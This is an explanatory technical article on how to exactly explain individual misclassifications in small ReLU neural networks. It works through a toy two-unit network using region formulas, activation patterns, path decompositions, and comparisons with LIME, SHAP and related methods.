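# Exact explanations of individual misclassifications in small neural networks

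## What does it mean to explain a misclassification exactly?

A neural network classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, the features of an input, and returns a class. It misclassifies an input when that class differs from the label people have given the input. In a large network, millions or billions of adjustable numbers affect every answer, and nobody can fully trace how the network reached a wrong one. A small network's whole calculation may fit on a page, in which case anyone who has its adjustable numbers can work out exactly what produced a given error. Researchers in machine learning, formal verification and automated reasoning have each developed ways to do this, but they don't all mean the same thing by an explanation.

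### How a small classifier reaches an answer

A feedforward network passes numbers through layers of units, from the input through one or more hidden layers to the output. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant, the bias, to get a value z. A hidden unit then applies an activation function to z. The most common one in this literature is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns all others into 0. A hidden unit is "on" when its z is above 0 and "off" otherwise.

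In matrix notation, with a⁽⁰⁾ standing for the input x, hidden layer l computes

z⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁾a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾ and a⁽ˡ⁾ = max(0, z⁽ˡ⁾),

where W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the layer's weights and b⁽ˡ⁾ its biases. The output layer takes one more weighted sum, without a ReLU. In a two-class network that sum is a single number, the score. If the score is above 0 the network answers "positive", and otherwise "negative". Many classifiers go on to convert scores into probabilities, but the usual conversions preserve order, so the winning class stays the same and an explanation can work with the score. Where there are several classes, the number to explain is the wrong class's output minus the right class's output. It is above 0 whenever the wrong class outranks the right one.

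A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show all of this. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 4, and it computes:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- score = h1 − 2·h2 − 0.5

Nobody trained this network. Its weights are round numbers that keep the arithmetic short, and the labels of the three errors below are stipulations. Running the network forward on each of them gives:

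| Error | Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Score | Answer | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 3) | 2 | 0 | 2 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.5 | positive | negative |
| B | (4, 1.5) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 − 5 − 0.5 = −2 | negative | positive |
| C | (0.5, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | negative | positive |

A is a false positive, meaning its label is negative but the network classifies it as positive. B and C are false negatives, for different reasons. At B both hidden units are on, and h2 lowers the score by more than h1 raises it. At C both units are off, so the score is just the output bias of −0.5, the same as for an input of (0, 0).

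The arithmetic in every row is correct. The score at A is 1.5 whatever the label is, and if someone decided that A had been mislabelled, correcting the label would remove the error without changing any number in the row. So an exact explanation of a misclassification is, strictly, an explanation of the network's answer, and the same methods work on correct answers. Whether the label is right depends on facts about the world and can't be determined from the weights.

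### What counts as small

No agreed threshold separates small networks from large ones. Near the bottom of the range is *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters (weights and biases) that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026. One of them, with ten parameters and two ReLU units, is meant to find the position of the second-largest of two numbers, and it fails on roughly one input in 13,000. It processes the numbers one at a time with the same weights, but for a sequence of fixed length this can be unrolled into an ordinary layered calculation. The example network above has nine parameters, counting a bias of 0.

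Experiments on exact explanation have mostly used somewhat bigger networks. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, trained networks with 8, 12 and 28 hidden units on tabular data such as flower measurements and spam statistics. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, used 22 hidden units to classify points in a plane and 10 to classify pictures of clothing. A digit classifier in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) has ten layers of ten ReLU units. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) describes a controller with five layers of 30 units and a network of about 13,000 parameters from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A few hundred hidden units is a fair upper end for "small" here.

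The number of hidden units is often a better measure of a network's size than the number of parameters. The clothing networks of Chu and colleagues have more than 6,000 parameters, because each of the eight units in the first hidden layer has a weight for each of 784 pixels. But they have only ten hidden units, which can be on or off in at most 1,024 combinations, and the number of combinations determines how much computation some exact questions require.

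Even models with dozens to hundreds of parameters can be remarkably hard to interpret fully, as Hilton (2026) points out in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*. Explaining a single answer from such a model is a much more modest goal.

### Exact and approximate accounts

Chu and colleagues call an interpretation exact only if it is a model mathematically equivalent to the network. That standard applies to whole networks. For a single error, a narrower standard is enough. The explanation must make a claim that follows from the weights and is true of the network itself for every input in a stated domain. The domain might be one input, a small neighbourhood around it, or every input the network could receive.

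A claim about a network can be true for some inputs and false for others, so an exact explanation should state its domain. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) gives a toy network with a single unit, max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.5), which answers 1 when that value is above 0. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the network answers 1 if and only if at least one input is 1, which is a logical "or". This is no longer true if the inputs can be fractions, because (0.3, 0.3) gives 0.1 and the network answers 1 although neither input is 1.

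A forward pass and some matrix multiplication are enough to establish an exact claim about one input. A claim about infinitely many inputs needs a verifier, a program that either proves a statement about the network's outputs over a whole set of inputs or finds a counterexample. *Reluplex* (2017) is an early and influential verifier, which its developers tested on the ACAS Xu networks. It adapts a standard algorithm for linear constraints and splits into cases, with a unit either on or off, where it has to. In the worst case, it must check every combination of units being on or off. Like most such software, it uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, so "exact" in practice means exact up to rounding. Rounding seldom matters unless a score is very close to 0.

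The best-known explanation methods don't use the network's weights. Their great advantage is that they work on any classifier, including one whose weights are secret. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input, typically by removing features, and records the classifier's output on each. It then fits a linear model with few features to these outputs, giving the most influence to the copies nearest the original. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and defines an explanation model as an "interpretable approximation of the original model". SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, in which a feature's share is its average effect on the output over all the orders in which one could add the features. The number of feature subsets doubles with every extra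 feature, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample. One popular version, Kernel SHAP, does this by fitting a linear model to outputs on altered inputs, and *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats it as a local approximation of the network. With two or three features, sampling is unnecessary, but the shares still depend on what one chooses to substitute for an absent feature.

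Error C shows how probing a network without knowing its weights can give a wrong explanation. Both hidden units are off at C and at every point within about 0.35 of it, so the score is constant there and neither feature affects it. Suppose someone without the weights probes the network in steps of 1. Raising x1 from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the score from −0.5 to −1, and raising x2 from 1 to 2 lifts it from −0.5 to 0. A linear model through these three points gives x1 a weight of −0.5 and x2 a weight of +0.5, and predicts a score of −0.5 if both features go up by 1. The network's actual score at (1.5, 2) is 1, so its answer is positive. LIME would reduce the problem by using far more points and favouring nearby ones. Smaller steps would remove it here, but nobody can tell how small they need to be without the weights.

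The same gap appears in experiments. Chu and colleagues took 600 test images from each of two clothing tasks and compared the network's predictions with those of LIME's fitted models. The predictions differed somewhat for ankle boots versus bags and dramatically for coats versus pullovers, a harder pair. On the harder pair, some of LIME's predicted probabilities fell outside the range from 0 to 1. OpenBox, their exact method, matched the network on every image. This was expected because OpenBox rewrites the network's own formula, so the informative result is the size of LIME's error.

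*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) makes a similar comparison for methods that pick out a set of features supposedly enough to fix the answer. It used a verifier to check two sampling methods, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images from each of three datasets. The sets that Anchors chose fixed the answer for 25% of handwritten digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of small colour photographs, so anyone who read them as guarantees would usually have been wrong. SIS did no better than 25% on any dataset. Sets built with the verifier passed every time, again by construction. The test is harsh on Anchors, which is designed only to find sets that hold with high probability. Anchors was also much faster, taking about half a second per digit, while the verifier-based method took two minutes.

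Approximate methods can still be useful. Barua and colleagues averaged feature importances over a test set and found that, for three-layer networks on four flower measurements, LIME and SHAP ranked the features in the same order as the exact calculation. On spam data with 57 features, the rank correlation between LIME and the exact calculation was only 0.48, and both LIME and SHAP gave different answers when rerun with new random seeds. Averages over a test set are also of little use for explaining a single misclassified input.

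### Four questions about one error

"How did this answer come about?" can mean at least four things, and each has its own exact answer.

One exact explanation is the formula that produced the score. Once we know which hidden units are on, we can replace each ReLU with either its input or 0, which leaves a linear formula in the features. Chu et al. and Barua et al. both compute this formula directly from the weights.

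Another way to explain a misclassification is to trace the paths from each feature through the hidden units to the output. A feature can have opposite effects along different paths. At B, x1 raises the score through h1 and lowers it through h2, which a single overall weight for x1 would hide. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) builds its explanations from chosen subsets of the hidden units, so it can give several explanations of the same input.

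Formulas and paths describe the calculation that took place. The remaining two questions concern inputs the network never received. The first is which features were enough to force the answer. Marques-Silva calls explanations of this kind abductive and describes them as answers to "Why?" At A, for example, one could hold x2 at 3, let x1 take any value from 0 to 4, and check whether the answer is always positive. Testing a thousand values of x1 would not prove this, because the range contains infinitely many, so the check requires a verifier or a proof by hand.

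Finally, an explanation can identify a change that would have corrected the answer. Marques-Silva's contrastive ("Why not?") explanations identify features whose change can alter the class. A counterfactual also gives a specific nearby input that the network classifies differently, which shows how far the features have to move. Barua and colleagues use the linear formula for such what-if calculations, and their results are exact until the change switches a hidden unit on or off. At C, no move shorter than about 0.35 alters the score, so a correction has to switch on h1 first, which takes it beyond the range where the formula is exact.

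## How can the decision on one input be written as a linear formula?

When every hidden unit is fixed as on or off, a linear formula with one weight per feature and a constant gives exactly the network's score for one input.

### From activation pattern to formula

Start by running the network forward and recording which hidden units are on. This list is the activation pattern. For each hidden layer l, write the pattern down the diagonal of a square matrix D⁽ˡ⁾, with a 1 for every unit that is on, a 0 for every unit that is off, and zeros everywhere else. At this input, multiplying by D⁽ˡ⁾ has the same effect as applying the ReLU:

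a⁽ˡ⁾ = max(0, z⁽ˡ⁾) = D⁽ˡ⁾z⁽ˡ⁾

The ReLUs were the only non-linear steps, so the rest is substitution. In a network with two hidden layers,

score = W⁽³⁾D⁽²⁾(W⁽²⁾D⁽¹⁾(W⁽¹⁾x + b⁽¹⁾) + b⁽²⁾) + b⁽³⁾.

Multiplying out the brackets separates the part that depends on x from the part that doesn't. The score is w·x + c, where

w = W⁽³⁾D⁽²⁾W⁽²⁾D⁽¹⁾W⁽¹⁾

c = W⁽³⁾D⁽²⁾W⁽²⁾D⁽¹⁾b⁽¹⁾ + W⁽³⁾D⁽²⁾b⁽²⁾ + b⁽³⁾.

This is the region formula. Each additional hidden layer adds a mask and a weight matrix to the product. The zeros in the masks remove every path through a unit that is off, so w is a sum over the paths whose units are all on.

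The same masks show where else the formula holds. It holds for every input with the same activation pattern, and each hidden unit contributes one condition: its z must be above 0 if it is on and at most 0 if it is off. With the pattern fixed, each z is itself linear in the features. For the second hidden layer it is

z⁽²⁾ = W⁽²⁾D⁽¹⁾W⁽¹⁾x + W⁽²⁾D⁽¹⁾b⁽¹⁾ + b⁽²⁾.

The conditions are therefore linear inequalities, and Chu and colleagues prove that the inputs satisfying all of them form a convex region with flat sides. So if two inputs have the same activation pattern, every point on the straight line between them has it too, and the formula is exact at all of those points.

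In the example network, W⁽¹⁾ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), b⁽¹⁾ is (−2, 0), W⁽²⁾ is (1, −2) and b⁽²⁾ is −0.5. At A only h1 is on, so the diagonal of D⁽¹⁾ is (1, 0). Masking turns W⁽²⁾ into (1, 0), and multiplying this by W⁽¹⁾ gives the weights (1, 1). The constant is 1·(−2) − 0.5 = −2.5. At B both units are on and the mask changes nothing, so the weights are 1·(1, 1) − 2·(1, −1) = (−1, 3). At C the mask is all zeros, so the weights are (0, 0) and the constant is the output bias, −0.5.

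| Error | Units on | Region | Region formula | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | h1 | x1 + x2 > 2 and x1 ≤ x2 | x1 + x2 − 2.5 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | h1, h2 | x1 + x2 > 2 and x1 > x2 | −x1 + 3·x2 − 2.5 | −4 | 4.5 | −2 |
| C | none | x1 + x2 ≤ 2 and x1 ≤ x2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

None of this takes much computing. Collapsing one of Chu and colleagues' clothing networks (784 pixels, then layers of 8, 2 and 2 units) takes 15,700 multiplications by their count. The masks don't have to be built by hand either, because the weights w are the gradient of the score (the rate at which it changes as each feature changes), and standard software computes gradients automatically. The constant is then c = score − w·x. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* uses this shortcut for part of a network. At B the gradient is (−1, 3) and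 w·x is 0.5, so c = −2 − 0.5 = −2.5, as before.

### What the contributions mean

A feature's contribution is its value times its weight in the region formula. The contributions and the constant add up exactly to the score. At A, the features contribute 4 points, which outweighs the constant of −2.5. x2 supplies 3 of those points, so it accounts for most of this false positive. At B, the two features nearly cancel because x2 adds 4.5 and x1 subtracts 4. The remaining 0.5 is far too little to offset the constant.

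C is different because there is no feature to blame. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) calls a pattern trivial if an entire layer is switched off, which makes the network's output constant across the region. The useful information about C is in the inequalities that bound its region. h1 switches on only if x1 + x2 exceeds 2, and at C the sum is 1.5. Chu and colleagues routinely report the weights in these inequalities, along with those in the region formula, to explain why an input fell in its region.

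An input's contribution to a linear formula is its weight multiplied by its value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between weights and contributions with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts put into two investments. The next dollar would add more to the prediction if it went into the second investment, whose weight is almost ten times as large. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the $115,000 total. Explaining how a wrong score arose therefore requires the contributions, because the weights show only how a small change to the input would change the score.

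A feature's contribution can also differ from the amount the score would fall if the feature were 0. Setting x2 to 0 at A gives the input (1, 0), where h1 is off, h2 is 1 and the score is −2.5. The score drops by 4, although x2's contribution was 3, because the change moves the input into another region. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that the contributions from gradient × input (the calculation used here) and four related methods match the effect of zeroing every possible group of features only if the network behaves linearly. One number per feature isn't enough to express how features interact.

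The contributions also depend on what 0 means. If we recorded x2 as its difference from 3 and adjusted the biases to compensate, the network would give the same answers, but at A the contribution of x2 would be 0 and the constant would be +0.5. Barua and colleagues standardised the continuous features in their experiments, so 0 stands for each such feature's average in the training data, which is often a more sensible reference than a literal zero.

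### Where the formula stops holding

Applying A's formula to B gives 4 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 3, which would make B a confident positive, but the network's score at B is −2. The formula omits h2 because h2 was off at A.

Sudjianto and colleagues measured how well each region's formula works outside that region in trained networks. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 units to separate two noisy concentric circles of points, then extracted the formula for every region that contained training data. They tested each formula on all of the training data using AUC, the probability that a formula scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the most populated region, with 62 training points, the formula had an AUC of 0.74 on its own points and 0.50 on the full set. The next formula's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.50. This isn't surprising, because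 no straight line separates a circle from the ring around it. Some formulas from a network trained on credit data worked well outside their own regions.

Even a short move can make the formula misleading. At A the weight of x1 is +1, so raising x1 raises the score, but only until x1 reaches 3. Then h2 switches on and the score begins to fall. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) discusses this problem in methods that search for better inputs by following the gradient, because a step may leave the region where the gradient is correct.

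So it helps to know how far away the nearest boundary is. A hidden unit's boundary is the flat surface where its z equals 0, and the distance from an input to that surface is |z| divided by the length of z's gradient with respect to the input. The smallest of these distances over all hidden units is the distance to the edge of the region. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) derives this, and *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) uses the same measure. In the example network, both gradients have length √2. At A, the distance is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 for either unit. At B, the nearest boundary is the one where h2 would switch off, at a distance of 2.5/√2 ≈ 1.77. At C, the distance to the nearest boundary is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35.

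The gradient must be taken with respect to the input. Barua and colleagues instead divide |z| by the length of the unit's own incoming weights, which is equivalent only in the first hidden layer. Take a network with one feature x, a first-layer unit max(0, 10x), and a second-layer unit whose z is the first unit's output minus 1. At x = 0.3, the second unit's z is 2. Its incoming weight is 1, so their formula puts its boundary 2 away, but z reaches 0 at x = 0.1, which is 0.2 away. So for networks with two and three hidden layers, the safe ranges they report for what-if changes are not reliable as distances between inputs.

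Crossing a boundary doesn't always change the formula. For instance, if a unit's outgoing weights are all 0, switching it on has no effect on the score. *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks* (2020) therefore distinguishes activation regions from linear regions in a wider sense. All inputs in an activation region share the same pattern, and the region is always convex. A linear region can join several activation regions and needn't be convex. The formula holds at least as far as the nearest boundary.

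The contributions can jump at a boundary between regions, although the score can't. The input (2, 2) lies on the border between A's region and B's region, and both formulas give it a score of 1.5. In A's formula, x1 contributes 2 and x2 contributes 2, while in B's they contribute −2 and 6. Two nearly identical inputs on either side of that point would have nearly identical scores, but x1 would count in favour of a positive answer in A's region and against it in B's, and both explanations would be exact. It seems wise to report the distance to the boundary along with the contributions, and also to compute the neighbouring formula when that distance is tiny.

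### OpenBox, unwrapping and Re3

Researchers already knew that ReLU networks are piecewise linear when Chu and colleagues introduced OpenBox in 2018. They turned this fact into a method of explanation, with a closed formula for a fixed input and a proof about the shape of the regions. They wanted explanations to be exact and also consistent, meaning that similar inputs should get similar explanations.

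They tested consistency on the sampled clothing images from their comparison of OpenBox with LIME. For each image, they found its nearest neighbour and computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, which is 1 when the weights point in the same direction. OpenBox scored exactly 1 on about half of the images, and LIME scored markedly lower throughout. The perfect scores follow from the method, because two images in the same region share a formula. The other half is more informative because the neighbours can lie in different regions, where OpenBox doesn't guarantee consistency. In the (2, 2) example, the weights on the two sides have a cosine similarity of only 0.45.

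In another experiment, Chu and colleagues tested whether the weights identify pixels that affect the prediction. They set the most heavily weighted pixels of an image to 0 and recorded how much the network's predicted probability changed. On average, zeroing the pixels weighted most heavily by OpenBox changed the prediction more than zeroing the same number selected by LIME. The gap was wider when the network was distinguishing ankle boots from bags. Chu and colleagues attribute this to most of the network's probabilities on that task being close to 0 or 1, which left LIME little variation to learn from.

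Exact weights can still be hard to read. In an ordinary network trained to distinguish coats from pullovers, the weights formed a cluttered picture. Chu and colleagues then trained a second network whose weights had to be non-negative and mostly 0. Its region weights clearly highlighted the collar and breast of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover. In this case at least, the more readable formula came with almost no loss of test accuracy, which was 86.7%, against 86.8% for the ordinary network.

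Chu and colleagues also looked at some images that the constrained networks had misclassified with high probability. One was a coat with a scattered mosaic pattern, which overlapped more with the pullover weights than with the coat weights. Another was an ankle boot with unusually many bright pixels in the upper left corner, a region the network had learned to associate with bags. The overlap between image and weights is part of the calculation, but the idea that the mosaic pattern caused the error is a person's interpretation of the picture. It is plausible, but they didn't remove the pattern to see whether the answer changed.

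Sudjianto and colleagues arrived at the same formula in 2020 under the name "unwrapping" and used it to inspect whole networks, including one for credit risk in home lending. In the credit-data network, 98.2% of the occupied regions contained training examples of only one class, and in the circles network 84.9% did. They consider the formulas for such small, thinly populated regions unreliable. The formula still matches the network's computation exactly, but the network had no training examples in the region from which to learn how the two classes differ there, so the weights may not reflect any real pattern in the data. If a misclassified input falls in such a region, this is a reason for caution in interpreting its contributions.

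Re3 (Barua et al., 2026) computes the formula for each input separately and reports how much every feature contributed to the class outputs and probabilities. OpenBox produces identical formulas. It also works on a single input and, when applied to a dataset, visits only the regions that contain data, although Barua et al. present it as a method that enumerates all regions and Re3 as the practical alternative. Re3 mainly adds the breakdown into contributions and a convenient set of tools.

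### Several classes and probabilities

With several classes, the output layer and the region formula each have one row of weights per class. The score is the wrong class's output minus the right class's output, so its weights and constant are the wrong class's minus the right class's. If a third class also came close, comparing it requires a separate subtraction.

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) gives a good reason to explain the difference between the two classes' outputs rather than the wrong class's output alone. Most classifiers turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each output and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every class's output leaves these probabilities unchanged, even if the amount depends on the input. Suppose the example network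 had two outputs, score + 5·x1 for "positive" and 5·x1 for "negative". It would give the same answer as before on every input, but the contribution of x1 to the "positive" output at A would be 6 instead of 1. Subtracting one output from the other cancels the extra term. Chu and colleagues read one row of weights per class, so their pictures of "coat" and "pullover" features are open to this objection.

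*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this problem in an image classifier altered by adding the same term to every class output. The term depended on one corner of the classifier's final pooling layer. The probabilities stayed the same, but heatmaps based on a single class output became strongly distorted.

One could explain the probability instead, but then exactness is lost. If y_c is the probability of class c and z_i is the output for class i, the rate at which y_c changes with a feature x is

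∂y_c/∂x = y_c · Σ_i y_i · (∂z_c/∂x − ∂z_i/∂x).

The formula contains the differences between classes, each weighted by a probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the equivalent for Grad-CAM, a popular way of making heatmaps from gradients. The softmax is curved, so the rate at which the probability changes is correct only at the input itself, but Barua and colleagues multiply this rate by the feature values and call the results exact probability contributions. At A, a score of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.818 for "positive", and the rate is 0.149 times the rate for the score. The contributions become 0.149 for x1 and 0.447 for x2, and the constant becomes −0.373. They add up to 0.224, which matches neither the probability nor its excess over one half, 0.318.

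Contributions to the probability shrink most for confident errors. At a score of 10, the factor of 0.149 falls to about 0.00005, so every contribution nearly vanishes. Lerma and Lucas still prefer probabilities in general, because a single probability captures a feature's whole effect on the loss that the network was trained to minimise, but they make an exception for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. For a single error, the difference between two class outputs avoids both problems. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities (at A, ln(0.818/0.182) = 1.5), and the contributions and the constant add up to it exactly.

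### Activations without linear regions

The derivation works for any activation function made of straight pieces. Leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative values by a small number such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with 0, so D has that number on its diagonal where ReLU would give 0. The derivation does not work for smooth functions such as tanh, because their slope changes continuously and no single linear formula holds over any region. Chu and colleagues left smooth activations to future work, and Barua and colleagues say that an exact breakdown into linear pieces is impossible for these functions.

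Oh (2025), in *A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks*, proposes NNexplainer, a weight-based method that at first seems to get around this. It divides each unit's output by its weighted sum z and uses this ratio where the region formula has a 0 or 1. It then multiplies the weights and ratios layer by layer, starting from the feature values. For a ReLU, the ratio is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so the method gives the contributions already described. For leaky ReLU, which Oh used in the main test, the ratio again equals the slope. In that test, the contributions added up to the predicted house price of about $29,060, with the number of rooms adding $71,670 and several other features lowering the price.

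However, Oh's published algorithm has no bias terms. If the network has biases and they count towards z, the method gives A contributions of 1 and 3, which add up to 4, but the score is 1.5. The missing −2.5 is the constant, and without it a reader can't tell how close the network came to the right answer.

Oh says the method applies to all types of feedforward network. What it guarantees for smooth activations is much weaker, and the analysis of Ancona and colleagues shows why. They studied layer-wise relevance propagation, a 2015 method that passes the output back through the network in proportion to each unit's share of the weighted sum, and proved that it amounts to using the same ratio of output to z. (It also adds a small stabilising term to the denominator. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses a fairly large one, 0.1, which damps the contribution of units with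 small z, so even on a ReLU network the result only resembles the exact one.)

For tanh, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. At z = 2 this is 0.48, whereas the slope at that point is 0.07. The contributions therefore greatly overstate the effect of a small change in a feature. The sigmoid function outputs 0.5 at z = 0, so its ratio jumps from about −50 at z = −0.01 to about +50 at z = 0.01, although the function hardly changes in between. Ancona and colleagues found that relevance propagation failed to produce meaningful attributions in their experiments with sigmoid networks.

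In a tanh network without biases, Oh's contributions still add up to the score. This guarantee is weak, because many other ways of dividing the score among the features would also add up to it.

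## Which activation paths produced the error?

The region formula gives each feature a single weight, which is the sum of the feature's effects along every path through the network. Splitting that weight by path shows which hidden units raised the score and which lowered it.

### From one formula to many paths

An activation path starts at a feature, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the output. Its weight is the product of the weights along the way, and it is active when every unit on it is on. For a network with two hidden layers, multiplying out the masked matrices entry by entry gives

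score = Σ W⁽³⁾ₖ W⁽²⁾ₖⱼ W⁽¹⁾ⱼᵢ xᵢ + Σ W⁽³⁾ₖ W⁽²⁾ₖⱼ b⁽¹⁾ⱼ + Σ W⁽³⁾ₖ b⁽²⁾ₖ + b⁽³⁾,

where i runs over the features, j over the first-layer units that are on, and k over the second-layer units that are on. The first sum has one term per active path. The others carry each hidden unit's bias along the rest of the route to the output. This step only rearranges the region formula, so the total is exactly the score. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) derives the same split for any depth, and *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (2021) describes the active paths as a subnetwork that produces the output.

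*Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that the number of paths from one input feature to one output is the product of the hidden layers' widths. The largest tabular networks of Barua and colleagues have hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4 units, which gives 512 paths per feature. With 57 spam features, there are 29,184 paths to each output, plus 549 bias terms. Fewer are active for any one example. If half the units in each layer are active, so are 64 of the 512 paths from each feature. The count grows quickly with depth. The digit classifier with ten layers of ten units has only 100 hidden units but ten billion paths from each pixel to each output.

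We can explain the score without listing every path. *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (2016) splits a network's output into the contribution from active paths that pass through a given unit and the contribution from those that avoid it. The first part equals the unit's value times the summed weights of the active paths from that unit to the output. So we can get the score by computing this number for each unit in one hidden layer, then adding the results and the biases of the later layers. For the first layer of the spam network, this takes 16 numbers instead of 29,184.

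### Suppressing units and units that stayed off

At error B, both hidden units are on and all four paths are active:

| Route at B | From x1 | From x2 | Bias | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through h1 | 4 | 1.5 | −2 | 3.5 |
| Through h2 | −8 | 3 | 0 | −5 |
| Output bias | | | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | −4 | 4.5 | −2.5 | −2 |

The bottom row is the region formula from before. The rows above it show that h1 alone would have produced a positive answer, which the formula hides. B is a false negative because h2 suppressed the score, and x1 drove that suppression. A list of activations would not reveal this, since h1 and h2 are both well above 0. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui et al., 2026) makes the same point about image classifiers, where a highly active unit may inhibit the output.

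At A, only h1 is on, so the paths through h1 reproduce the contributions in the region formula. h2 contributes nothing because it is off, but it would have lowered the score if x1 had been well above x2. A high score therefore partly depends on x1 not exceeding x2.

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) call this an encoded absence. A unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. A unit can do this by combining a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept with some other source of positive input. Their example is a tiny hand-built motion detector in which one output adds evidence of rightward motion and subtracts evidence of leftward motion. Standard attribution methods failed to show that this output depends on the absence of leftward motion. To reveal such dependence, they compute attributions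 for the same output on other inputs, including some that contain the suppressing concept. For A, that would mean looking at an input such as B, where h2 is on.

At C, no path is active. The path sum is exact but nearly useless, because it assigns 0 to every path that might have been active. Other ways of crediting units have the same limitation. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) proves that a unit whose output is 0 has a Shapley value of 0 when the baseline is 0.

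To find which inactive unit caused the miss, we also need to know how far each unit's z was below 0 and the weight of its route to the output. At C, z is −0.5 for both units. The outgoing weight is +1 for h1 and −2 for h2, so only h1 could have raised the score. C is a false negative because h1 stayed off, but merely switching it on would not have been enough, since h1 has to exceed 0.5 to outweigh the output bias. In a deeper network, other inactive units may block the routes onward from an inactive unit, so we have to check those too.

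### Explaining an answer with a few chosen paths

*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, AISTATS 2024) explains a network's answer with a selection of its paths. Here a path is a connected set of hidden units, so each path covers all the input features at once. A one-way path has at most one unit per layer, while a multi-way path can have several. A complete path has at least one unit in every hidden layer. The formula for a one-way complete path multiplies the input by the weights along the path, then adds the bias of the path's first unit multiplied by the weights after that unit. The formula for a multi-way path adds up all the one-way complete paths inside it. If the path includes every active unit, this sum is the region formula without the biases of later layers.

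The algorithm works backwards from the output, selecting units for the class the user wants explained. For each unit in the last hidden layer, it multiplies the unit's value by its weight to each class output and applies a softmax across the classes. It keeps the units with the highest softmax values for the chosen class, up to a maximum number called the width, and discards any whose softmax value is not above 1 divided by the number of classes. It then moves back a layer and repeats this, counting only routes through the units already selected. The user also sets the depth, which is the number of layers to cover. In the layers below those, the method uses the ordinary gradient through all active units.

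Lim and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small network that computes:

- u1 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- u2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 4)
- v = max(0, u1 − u2 + 2)
- score = v − 1

At the input (1, 4), u1 is 3, u2 is 1, v is 4 and the score is 3. The path through u1 and v adds 3, the path through u2 and v subtracts 1, and the biases add 2 and subtract 1. With a width of 1 and "positive" as the class to explain, the algorithm selects u1 and v. (The paper's importance values, 0.953 for u1 and 0.269 for u2, don't match its softmax formula, which gives 0.998 and 0.119, but both pairs lead to the same selection.) Lim and colleagues argue that the path through u1 and v is a more consistent explanation than the region formula, which mixes a path favouring the positive class with one favouring the negative class.

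But the network did compute that mixture. The full sum over paths gives the score exactly. A selected path accounts for only its own share, so the explanation should also report the remainder. At (1, 4), the selected path contributes 3 and the score is 3. The remainder is 0 only because a suppressing path of −1 and biases of +2 and −1 cancel, so the positive and negative parts of a remainder are worth reporting separately.

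The remainder matters more at B. To explain the answer "negative", the algorithm selects h2, whose path contributes −5. The actual score is −2, and the remainder of +3 comes from h1 and the output bias. Someone who saw only the selected path would think B was much further from a positive answer than it is. The algorithm favours units that support the chosen class, so it tends to leave out whatever opposed the error. It helps to run the algorithm for the right class too, as Lim and colleagues do in their error analysis.

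That analysis covers one image, a mantis that the large image classifier VGG-16 labelled as a prison. The paths for "prison" highlighted the background. The paths for "mantis", which the network ranked second, highlighted regions supporting the correct class. Lim and colleagues conclude that the background resembled prison bars, which is a reasonable reading of the heatmaps, but they report no test with the background changed.

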